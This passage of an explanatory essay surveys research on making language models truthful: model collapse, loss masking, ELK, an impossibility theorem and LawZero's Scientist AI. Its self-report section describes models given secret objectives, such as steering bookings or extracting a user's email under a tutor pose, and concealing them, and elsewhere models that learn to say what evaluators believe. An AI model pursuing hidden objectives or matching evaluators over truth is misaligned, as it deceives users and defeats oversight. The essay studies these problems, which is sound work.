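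Sumit and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. A model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its own answers, and repeated the cycle five times. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the model became more confident. On the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

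Most of the extra confidence came from training on each sampled answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer instead of its own spread of answers. The rest came from a common sampling setting that leaves out the least likely words. When Sumit and colleagues removed both, the spread stayed constant over the rounds, as their proof predicts, although they ran this version only once. They also found, in a single run, that keeping only the half of the answers about which the model was most confident made it more overconfident than keeping a random half did. Filtering by the model's own confidence therefore seems a poor substitute for information about which answers are true.

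Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, also found a loss of facts. They repeatedly fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on mixtures of Wikipedia text and its own continuations. When the model was trained only on its own text, its accuracy on factual questions soon fell, although its answers still had the right form, and its output eventually became incoherent. The decline came later when its own text made up 50% or 25% of the mixture. Restricting the training text to world religions slowed the loss of accuracy on questions about that subject by a factor of 15. No run used only human text, so repeated fine-tuning itself could have caused some of the decline.

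Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, included the missing comparison. They trained two small models on 5,000 questions about medical research, each with the text needed to answer it. They then retrained one version of each model three times on its predecessor's answers and another on the original human answers, and measured what share of the diseases and chemicals named in an answer also appeared in the supplied text. For the larger model, with three billion parameters, this share fell by 24 percentage points in the first version and rose by nine in the second. The average answer grew from 42 to 60 words in the first and shrank from 43 to 38 in the second. A name missing from the supplied text is not necessarily an error, but the models trained on their predecessors' answers had apparently drifted towards longer answers with less support,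 and repeated fine-tuning does not explain this.

Warnings about collapse and guarantees against it often rest on different assumptions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of model-written text can cause collapse, whereas Wang and colleagues prove convergence for any fixed proportion below 100%, provided that developers keep adding fresh human data and discard none of the old data. The review also mentions watermarks, hidden patterns that would let developers recognise model-written text and filter it out. Filtering would bring the error rate back to that of human-written text, but a watermark does not show whether a statement is true.

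### When the record shows the mistake

Some records contain evidence about what is true. Suppose an assistant tells a user that a bakery is open on Sunday. The user replies from outside the bakery that it is shut, and the assistant apologises and gives the right hours. A model trained to predict all the assistant's words learns to apologise after such a complaint, but it also learns to give the wrong hours as often as the recorded assistant did.

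Developers can separate these two lessons with loss masking. They give every piece of text a weight w of 0 or 1, and training minimises

−Σ wᵢ log P(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ).

The model learns to imitate text with a weight of 1 in the usual way. Text with a weight of 0 stays in the history, so the model can use it to predict what follows, but training does not make the model more likely to write it. In the bakery conversation, the developer would give the wrong hours a weight of 0 and the apology a weight of 1.

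Masking can lower a model's error rate below the error floor if the weights depend on something correlated with whether an answer is true. Suppose a model errs 30% of the time, and users dispute a third of its false answers and none of its true ones. The developer masks the disputed answers and retrains an exact learner on the rest. Of every 100 answers, 20 false and 70 true ones remain, so the error rate falls to 22.2%. If the developer repeats the procedure on each new model's conversations with users, the rate falls to 16.0%, then 11.3%, then 7.8%. After these four rounds, the model makes fewer errors than the people in the earlier example, although it has trained only on its own answers.

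This works only for errors that users notice. If users share the misconceptions behind half of the false answers, nobody disputes those answers. The other errors disappear over time, and the error rate settles at 15/85, or 17.6%. An unreliable automatic checker has similar limits. Sumit and colleagues cite earlier work in which an external verifier brought improvements at first, but these levelled off or reversed unless the verifier was perfectly reliable.

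Without masking, a written correction may have little effect. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news article about the study *Negation neglect*, describes models trained on documents that contained both a false claim and statements that it was false. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal in the 100 metres. The models still tended to treat the claims as true, even when the documents repeated the denial many times. When the documents also gave the correct fact, such as the real winner's name, the models still affirmed the six claims tested 39.9% of the time on average. One likely reason is that ordinary training rewards the model for predicting the false sentence, even when the next sentence denies it. Masking the false sentence would remove that reward.

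### Watching an expert correct a novice

A record that includes mistakes can also be useful, because it can show how to recover from them. Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, tested this with small transformers that learned to find routes across a 20-by-20 grid. Entering some areas of the grid carried a penalty. A simulated expert always took the best route around these areas. A simulated novice ignored the penalties and headed straight for the goal, and the expert took over once the novice had made two moves in a row inside a penalized area. One group of models trained on 100,000 routes by the expert alone, and another on 100,000 routes by the novice with the expert's corrections.

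Neither kind of data was better for everything. When the direct route was harmless, both sets of models did well. When the route had to start inside a hazardous area, where the expert would never have been, the models trained on the expert alone failed to produce valid routes. The models trained on corrections often reached the goal, sometimes by the best route, even though no route in their training data had started there. Records of mistakes and recoveries thus reduced the drifting car's problem of compounding errors without a live expert. But when the start was safe and a hazardous area lay in between, the models trained on corrections went straight through it, because they had learned to repeat the novice's mistakes and then wait for the expert to step in.

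Yu and colleagues then added a tag before each stretch of a route to show whether the novice or the expert was in charge. They also varied how much of the data consisted of routes by the expert alone. When such routes made up 0.5% of the data, models trained with tags found the best way around the costly areas 30% of the time if the prompt contained the expert's tag. Models trained without tags almost never did, and their success rate rose only in proportion to the expert's share of the data, as frequency matching predicts.

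The corrections themselves also helped. When the models were trained with tags and at most 5% of the routes were by the expert alone, they did better if the remaining routes showed the expert correcting the novice than if they showed the novice continuing uncorrected. Presumably, the examples of the expert leaving penalized areas gave the models some evidence that the expert avoids them.

Models that had always seen a tag in training failed completely when the prompt lacked one. Hiding some of the tags during training prevented this, and without a tag in the prompt, the models then succeeded at the same rate as models trained without tags. The tags "expert" and "novice" also had no meaning for the models before training. A model could learn that experts and novices behave differently, but the researchers had to know which tag to put in the prompt.

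A language model's mistakes are its own and more varied than those of the novice, which was a separate program with one consistent fault. Yu and colleagues leave tests on natural conversation to later work. In old transcripts, the assistant and the corrected assistant usually have the same name, so a developer would have to distinguish them, as the tags did.

### Training a model to admit its mistakes

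In the bakery conversation, the assistant admitted its error only after the user pointed it out. A more demanding aim is for the model to admit, when asked, that its previous answer was false, without any hint from the user. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained a model to do this by imitation alone. They call the method self-report fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues began with 385 school-level questions, each with one correct and one false answer. They put each question in two short conversations, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it answers falsely, which made 770 examples. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. On new questions of the same kind, it answered falsely 39% of the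 time, and when asked, it correctly reported whether its answer was true 96% of the time. In the terms used earlier, the training made the model less truthful but taught it to be honest about its false answers.

They then tested whether this honesty carried over to very different tasks. In four long tasks, the model's instructions contained an objective and an order to keep it secret. In one, the model had to book only American Airlines flights while arranging travel, although they cost far more. In another, it had to pose as a tutor and get the user's email address. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had a secret objective and what it was.

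| | Original GPT-4.1 | After self-report fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a hidden objective (F1 score) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective revealed | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model admits most of its hidden objectives and rarely claims one it does not have. The fine-tuned model confessed falsely at most 1% of the time. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when its instructions supplied an innocent cover story. The training changed its reports, but the model still carried out the hidden objectives as often as before.

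When Li and colleagues masked the loss on the false answers and trained only on the admissions, detection fell sharply in two of the tasks and the model revealed no details in any of them. This was unexpected because masking seems safer, since it should keep the model from learning to answer falsely. Performance partly recovered when they kept the mask but added to those examples an instruction to answer falsely. The transfer apparently depends on the model admitting falsehoods that it would produce in that situation.

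To separate the effects of truth and belief, Li and colleagues collected very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 always gave a wrong answer, usually the same one. In one training set, the assistant correctly called the model's usual wrong answer false. In another, it called that answer true, in line with the model's belief. Training on reports that matched the facts produced little honesty about hidden objectives, while training on reports that matched the belief restored much of the effect. Training on correct answers can thus fail to teach honesty when the model believes otherwise, as Schulman's argument about fine-tuning would suggest.

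### Supplied mistakes and the model's own

A model that gives false answers to 39% of school questions is of little use as an assistant. Li and colleagues suggest using it only for interrogation: an unmodified model does the work, and the trained model is then given the transcript and questioned as if it had done the work itself. This method still detected most hidden objectives, but it revealed fewer details and was no longer robust to the cover stories.

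In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to remove the side effect. They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each of several hundred questions that it got right only some of the time. One training set used wrong answers that the model never gave, as in the original method, and the other used wrong answers that it had given. Everything else was the same. They then tested the models on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly.

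| Source of the wrong answers | Errors on factual questions | Honesty when told to conceal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9% | about 5 points |
| The model's own | 11% | 5 points |
| Supplied | 48% | 48 points |

The last column shows how much more often the model confessed after a wrong answer than after a right one when it was told to defend the answer and hide any mistake. A model that confessed at random would score zero. Training on the model's own mistakes preserved its accuracy but made it hardly any more honest under these instructions. This training also did much worse than training on supplied mistakes when the model had a hidden objective.

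Chaurasia and colleagues looked for an explanation and mostly ruled out possibilities. Mistakes that the model gave 13% of the time worked about as badly as mistakes that it gave 65% of the time, which counts against the idea that the model believed its mistakes and so was not confessing when it called them false. The model also rejected wrong answers from elsewhere as often as the other model did, 89% of the time, which suggests that it had not just learned to reject whatever it had said itself. The experiments used one model and mostly a single run of each version, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The direction agrees with the masking result, since in both cases the version that left the model's answers intact also left its honesty largely unchanged.

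That pattern suggests that self-report training may work because training on false answers makes the model dishonest in a narrow setting, training on admissions corrects this, and the correction then spreads to other settings. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 already judged planted answers correctly 99% of the time, so the admissions alone had almost nothing to correct. Training on the false answers alone reduced this to 72%. If this explanation is right, the experiments show that correcting dishonesty generalises, but not that training an honest model on honest admissions makes it more honest.

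If the model would have confessed without the training, a higher score might only mean that its confessions had become more thorough. The tests of Li and colleagues avoid this problem, because the original model denied every hidden objective. But confessing in those tests meant disobeying an instruction. In a separate test, the fine-tuned model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. Disobedience could therefore partly explain its confessions, although Li and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause.

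### What someone had to add

These methods can all use ordinary log-loss and need no reward signal. They differ in what someone has to know about the truth before training starts.

| Training data | Truth signal |
|---|---|
| The model's own text | None |
| The model's own text and fresh human text | None |
| Corrected novices, without tags | None beyond the corrections in the record |
| Corrected novices, with tags | Knowledge of which speaker is the expert |
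| Answers that no user disputed | Users' objections, used to choose what to imitate |
| Admissions of planted mistakes | An answer key that decides each admission |

The first three rows involve only imitation. A correction in an old transcript provides a separate signal about truth only when a developer uses it to decide which answers to mask. The last row has an exception. To write admissions that match the model's beliefs, Li and colleagues needed to know what the model would answer, so they asked it each question ten times. Honesty training can therefore replace part of the answer key with a record of the model's own answers, but this also teaches the model to affirm its errors.

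## Saying what is true or saying what people would say

An answer key covers only the questions that somebody can answer. A capable model may be most useful on other questions, because it has seen evidence that its users have not or draws better conclusions from the same evidence. But its training examples come from people. Where those people are right, the true answer is also the answer a person would give, so the examples don't show which of the two the model has learned to give.

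### Two programs that fit the same answers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes a model that is given video of recent events and answers questions about what comes next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To make the training data, developers cut the video short and have people answer questions about what happened afterwards. The model learns by ordinary imitation to predict these answers from the video and the question.

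Two quite different programs could fit the training answers equally well. Both contain a world model that predicts what will happen. An honest translator finds the relevant part of that model and puts it into words. A predictor of human answers uses the model to work out what the people who supplied the training answers would say. If those people answered every question correctly, both programs have the same log-loss. Now suppose a new video contains subtle signs that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow and that she will hide it. The translator reports the blackmail, but the predictor of human answers says that nothing unusual will happen, because people fooled by Alice would say so, even though its world model includes the blackmail.

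Christiano sees two reasons why training might produce the predictor of human answers. The first is that it may be the simpler program. The world model already contains people who speak the language, so the predictor only has to locate them, while a translator needs its own rules for connecting words to the world model. In his illustrative figures, the world model takes a trillion bits to write down, the translator adds 10,000 bits, and the predictor adds 1,000. A learner that halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit would favour the predictor by a factor of 2^9,000.

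The predictor also fits the data better when people make predictable mistakes. Suppose people answer 1% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and the model can predict when. A translator that allows for these mistakes by giving each true answer a probability of 99% incurs an average penalty of 0.08 bits per question, while the predictor incurs none. Even if the translator were the simpler program by 5,000 bits, its total penalty would exceed that advantage after about 62,000 questions. Random mistakes would not favor the predictor, because neither program could predict them and both would incur the same penalty.

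### What would favour the honest translator

Developers could add questions that ordinary people would get wrong and label them correctly. If the predictor of human answers gave each corrected label a probability of 1%, it would need 6.6 extra bits for each one, and about 1,350 corrections would cancel its 9,000-bit advantage. But people have to make the corrections, and a program that predicts what these careful checkers would say fits all the labels, corrected or not. Christiano puts its description length at 2,000 bits, still far below the translator's 10,000. Training would therefore probably produce a model that imitates the checkers, including their mistakes.

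His proposed remedy is to offset the bits the translator needs by saving bits elsewhere. The learner must learn a translator and a predictor of human answers together, and the two must agree on a set of questions that people answered correctly. Given the translator, this condition provides a lot of information about how the people in the world model use words, so the learner needs fewer bits to describe them. In the best case, this saves the full 10,000 bits. The pair then needs 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 bits beyond the world model, compared with 2,000 for the program that predicts the checkers. The developer uses the translator's answers.

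This margin depends on several assumptions that Christiano regards as optimistic. One is that the checkers are harder to simulate than ordinary people, which he thinks is plausible if the checkers use AI systems as large as the model. The method also needs the checkers' corrections, which are a truth signal from outside the original record.

### What the impossibility theorem shows

In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge", where latent means hidden from the people asking the questions. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with the planet Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody could observe it until Johann Galle used a suitable telescope in 1846. An AI system may know more than its developers because it has the equivalent of a telescope, or because it makes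 better use of the same data, as when a drone interprets laser scans that mean nothing to the person watching them.

They represent the problem as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In their weather example, arrows lead from the question and from the measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind to the system's answer, because the system receives them as inputs. Sunshine influences the measurements, but no arrow leads from it to the training score (a reward or a loss), because the score can depend only on things the developers observe, and they have no record of the sunshine.

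A change in the environment, such as a wind gauge jamming at zero, alters how one or more of these variables behave. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if its answers achieve the best possible expected score under every such change. If the developers score answers about the wind against another weather station, a robustly capable agent that learns of the jam will stop reporting "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

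The earlier theorem that a capable agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones, if it has enough information, depends on this demanding standard. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent close to optimal under every change must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. If its score falls short of the best by at most δ, the errors in its probabilities are at most proportional to δ. If the agent's observations also settle the answer to a question, an accurate model would give the true answer a probability of 1. When δ is small enough, the agent therefore gives the true answer a probability above 1/2, so its best guess is correct.

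The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes one decision, the best policy depends on the probabilities of events, and the answer affects the score only directly. The last condition excludes, for instance, a forecast that changes the weather it predicts. The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes.

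Where these conditions hold, true answers are also honest. But an agent that gave true answers throughout training is not necessarily honest. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model could have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict. The two policies differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

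Their impossibility theorem generalises this example. It has four main assumptions:

1. The training score gives an answer one point if it matches the evaluator's best guess about the truth, and zero otherwise.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in any situation used for training.
3. The evaluator would make mistakes in at least one situation outside training.
4. The training method is indifferent between all agents that are optimal in the training situations. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

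The theorem also assumes that each question unambiguously names one variable that the agent and the developers share. Under these assumptions, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which says what the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator, which have the same optimal policies during training but different ones outside it. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent method may produce it.

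The theorem shows only that this may happen, not how likely it is. It relies mostly on the assumption of indifference. A method that favours simpler programs violates this assumption and would produce the translator if the translator were simpler. A method that uses the model's internal states could also favour one program over another. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on correct behaviour alone, but whether real training favours the translator remains an open question.

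The result can be worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues call mistakes learnable if, for at least one question, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. When mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is dishonest in the environments their honesty theorem covers. If an engineer mislabels one piece of code in ten at random, the mistakes aren't learnable, because the honest answer is still the most likely to match the label. But if the engineer always overlooks a certain flaw, the best-scoring agent calls code with that flaw correct.

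The impossibility result covers imitation as well as reward. In the code example, the engineer's labels could come from an old record, and training a model to predict them with log-loss would leave the same ambiguity. If every label is correct and predictable, the translator and the predictor of the engineer both reach zero loss. The result does not carry over exactly when labels vary at random, because the theorem's score rewards the single most probable answer, whereas log-loss rewards accurate probabilities. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, including the Scientist AI.

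### Recording who said what

The Scientist AI is a proposal from LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The model is still trained to predict, but what it predicts is different. Even when a statement is false, it is true that somebody made it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is false, although it is true that Ptolemy wrote it.

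The formal version is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues. Its central component takes a statement y and a context x, and estimates

P(y | x, D),

the probability that y is true given x and the whole dataset D. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior. This starts from a prior over causal models, which are programs that describe how each fact depends on others, and reweights them by how well they explain the data. The prior favours shorter programs.

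Preparing the data, a step called epistemic contextualisation, and training on it work as follows:

1. An automated process gives each record one of two forms. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements take a factual form, "X". Almost everything else becomes a communication act, "source S asserted X", with the source, the place of publication and the date.
2. Text that is neither true nor false also becomes a communication act. "Hello!" turns into the statement that a certain person said "Hello!", which is true.
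3. Whenever a record says that S asserted X, training has to include "X is true" among the hidden variables that might explain the record. A second component, the Explainer, proposes others, such as S's motives.
4. The predictor assigns probabilities to these hidden variables, and training adjusts them so that together they explain the records well.
5. To find out whether X is true, a user asks about X in the factual form. Asking whether S would assert X gives a prediction about S instead.

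LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05, the probability that the statement is true. A language model's probability for the same words would measure how likely they are to appear in a text.

A single hidden fact can explain many records. If a drug works, that helps to explain the measurements in a trial and what doctors, patients and newspapers write about the drug in any language. A model without a variable for this fact has to explain each group of statements separately. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the shared fact because it compresses the data better. The method uses no reward signal, but it supplements the recorded text with a truth signal in the factual records and assumptions about the world in the prior.

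In theory, the design also avoids both confident guessing and self-delusion. In the earlier example of a research paper with ten equally likely authors, the ideal predictor assigns a probability of 10% to the statement that Maxwell wrote it. If the system releases a prediction, the predictor has to treat the release as an intervention. The release can then change the predictor's probabilities for future events but not for past ones, so the probability that Maxwell wrote the paper stays at 10%.

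### One claim worked through

Suppose the predictor initially gives a 20% probability to the claim that a certain herb cures headaches. It also gives a 50% probability to the hypothesis that web pages about the herb all repeat one seller's advertisement, which praises the herb whether or not it works. Otherwise, the writers have tried the herb independently, and each praises it with probability 90% if it works and 30% if it does not.

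The dataset contains ten pages that praise the herb, recorded as communication acts. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of ten favourable pages gives four weights:

- The herb works and the writers are independent: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9^10 = 0.035.
- The herb works and the pages repeat the advertisement: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- The herb does not work and the writers are independent: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3^10 = 0.000002.
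- The herb does not work and the pages repeat the advertisement: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The probability that the herb works is therefore 0.135/0.535, or 25%. We now add to the dataset measurements from a clinical trial that are ten times as likely if the herb does not work. These measurements are in factual form, whereas the researchers' published conclusion would be another communication act.

| Evidence | "The herb works" | "The next page will praise the herb" |
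|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 71% |
| Ten favourable pages | 25% | 99.3% |
| A hundred favourable pages | 20% | over 99.9% |
| Ten favourable pages and the trial | 3.3% | 99.9% |

The same predictor can give a probability near 1 to people praising the herb and near 0 to the herb working. A pure imitator reports only what people would say (the right-hand column). Increasing the number of pages that praise the herb from ten to a hundred lowers the probability that it works, because a hundred independent writers would be unlikely to all agree, even about a good remedy. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas a predictor trained on contextualised records would mainly learn about the people who make it.

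These results depend heavily on the prior. If the predictor had started with a 1% instead of a 50% probability that the pages repeated an advertisement, the ten pages would have raised the probability that the herb works to 90%. The method also cannot recover a truth that did not affect what people wrote. In the earlier example of two worlds where people write exactly the same things about a herb, the predictor would give the same answer in both. But it could at least answer 20% or 25%, while an imitator would confidently repeat what people say.

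### What the convergence argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough data and computation, the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior and confident errors become rare. For example, they would count it as a confident error if the predictor gave a statement more than 95% and the posterior gave it less than 90%. The argument rests on these assumptions:

- At least one causal model under consideration is correct, and the prior gives every model some weight.
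- As the dataset grows, it reveals everything about the causal model that observable facts could reveal. Nobody has selected the data to mislead the predictor.
- The training objective reaches its minimum only when the predictor matches the posterior on every query.
- The trained predictor does converge to the posterior, except on a share of users' queries that shrinks to zero.
- The causal models that best explain the data usually include facts about the world as central causes, and not just facts about what people said.
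- The predictor understands factual statements as intended, or remains uncertain where it does not.
- The causes of future events work in the same way as the causes of past ones.

The fourth assumption is very close to the conclusion, and once it is granted, the proof that confident errors become rare takes only a few lines. The fifth and sixth matter most for distinguishing truth from human opinion, and the paper supports them with informal arguments. Even if all seven hold, the predictor converges on the posterior, which can favour a falsehood when there is too little data or the prior is poor.

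### Who decides what counts as a fact

Someone or something has to verify the factual records. Bengio and colleagues reply that the process should be conservative and record a statement as a communication act unless it is a measurement, a computation or something proven. They accept that errors will occur, and recommend checks on data quality and more abstention where the stakes are high. They specify what contextualisation has to achieve but do not give a finished algorithm.

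The published examples blur the boundary between factual statements and communication acts. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. It is true, but people inferred it from many studies, and the formal paper treats scientific theories as communication acts when researchers communicate them.

A first version may use an even looser standard. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded before the formal paper appeared, Rob Wiblin suggested that language models could label who said what and produce a set of trusted facts, starting with those that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio answered that this was the plan. It is a practical way to begin, but it makes the underlying problem worse, because if every factual record is something that nearly everybody accepts, the factual form could come to mean "nearly everybody accepts this".

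Some claims, for example in ethics, may have no truth value. The predictor can still learn from the fact that someone made such a claim, and Bengio and colleagues limit their guarantee to statements that are definitely true or false.

### Truth or acceptance

The most serious doubt is whether the factual form will keep its meaning on claims that nobody has verified. Stricter verification does not remove this doubt, because every factual record is not only true but also something the verifiers accepted. The hidden variable "X is true" might therefore stand for "verifiers would accept X". This is Christiano's ambiguity again, with the verifiers in place of the people who answered questions about the video.

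Bengio and colleagues reply that the factual form gets its meaning from far more than the verified records. Training has to consider whether each claim is true, so the predictor uses the factual form in all subjects, including those without verified facts. The hidden variables also have to be consistent with each other. When two people contradict each other, both communication acts took place, but the two claims cannot both be true. The same fact has to explain paraphrases, translations and measurements, and a variable with a hidden second meaning would make the description of the data longer.

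These constraints favour truth over acceptance in many cases. A bridge's weakness helps explain an inspector's report, the cracks in photographs and a later collapse. The inspector's acceptance of the bridge explains only the report and what people did because of it. Acceptance is also less logically consistent than truth, since a committee can accept a claim and reject something that follows from it.

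The advantage shrinks when a fact leaves few traces apart from what people say. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that on subjects such as what people actually want, the records usually contain only communication acts. The hypothesis that a statement is true and the hypothesis that people accept it may then explain the data almost equally well. A subtle flaw in a program is a more hopeful case because it can cause a crash even if no engineer ever finds it, but the crash helps only if the data include it.

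According to this reply, the impossibility theorem does not apply if training favours an honest predictor over a predictor of the verifiers. It does so if the objective has its only minimum at the posterior and the predictor gives factual statements their intended meaning, because a predictor of the verifiers then has a higher loss. But both conditions still have to be met in a real system, and the second comes close to assuming that the predictor has learned the right translation. Bengio and colleagues say that they have only partly solved the problem of latent knowledge, because a network could contain beliefs that never appear in its verbal explanations.

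Experiments with ordinary training suggest that adding attributions to the text without changing the training objective would achieve little. *Negation neglect* found that models affirmed claims that their training documents had repeatedly marked as false, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that tags for reliable sources had only a small effect. Neither study tested the proposal itself, because the models had no hidden truth variables and no separate form for factual questions.

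Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of the predictor itself. One compares its answers when it is asked whether a claim is true and when it is asked what people would say about that claim. Others check whether its probabilities stay the same when a claim is translated or paraphrased, whether they are consistent across contradictory claims, and whether the factual form works in subjects where the training data contained mostly communication acts. An especially informative test would use claims that verifiers accepted at the time and that later evidence refuted, with the later evidence left out of training. If the predictor gave those claims low probabilities for good reasons, it would have learned something other than which claims verifiers accept.

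### Approximation and cost

No computer can calculate the exact posterior over such a large set of statements, so Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins. If the predictor is always within two percentage points of the posterior, an estimate below 3% means that the posterior probability is below 5%. The Explainer can reduce the error by proposing several sets of hidden facts, and the system then averages the results. But the developer has to know how large the error is to choose the margin, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work. The guarantee also covers only the queries that users typically ask, so the predictor could still be overconfident on a rare one.

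Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he does not expect training the predictor to cost much more than training current models, because it uses the same kinds of network and the same raw text. A company that used the predictor to monitor an existing AI system would need roughly twice the computing power to train both if they were equally capable, but Bengio thought a monitor that specialised in predicting harm could be smaller. The formal design starts from a randomly initialised network, so developers could not reuse a finished language model, although Bengio and colleagues think fine-tuning one would provide useful evidence.

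### What an accurate predictor would achieve

A predictor that met all these requirements would give well-founded probabilities, even on questions where people are usually wrong. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that it would be reliable rather than honest. On their account, honesty is tied to trust, and it makes sense to trust only something we could treat as a person. The Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and not to be an agent, so relying on it would be more like relying on a calculator. This objection is more about the word "honest" than about what the predictor would achieve, since Bengio and colleagues use the word to mean that the output follows the posterior and serves no other purpose.

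Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also argue that honesty is only one of the values a safe system needs, which does limit what the predictor achieves. A poisoner could use it to find out accurately whether a recipe will work. In an example from LawZero, the predictor gives a 55% probability that certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. Before releasing this figure, the system uses the predictor to estimate the probability that doing so will cause harm. The estimate is 30%, and the system withholds the figure. People have to define the harm and choose the threshold. The safeguard also relies on another factual query, so if the factual form has come to mean what verifiers would accept, the system will miss the harms that verifiers would miss.
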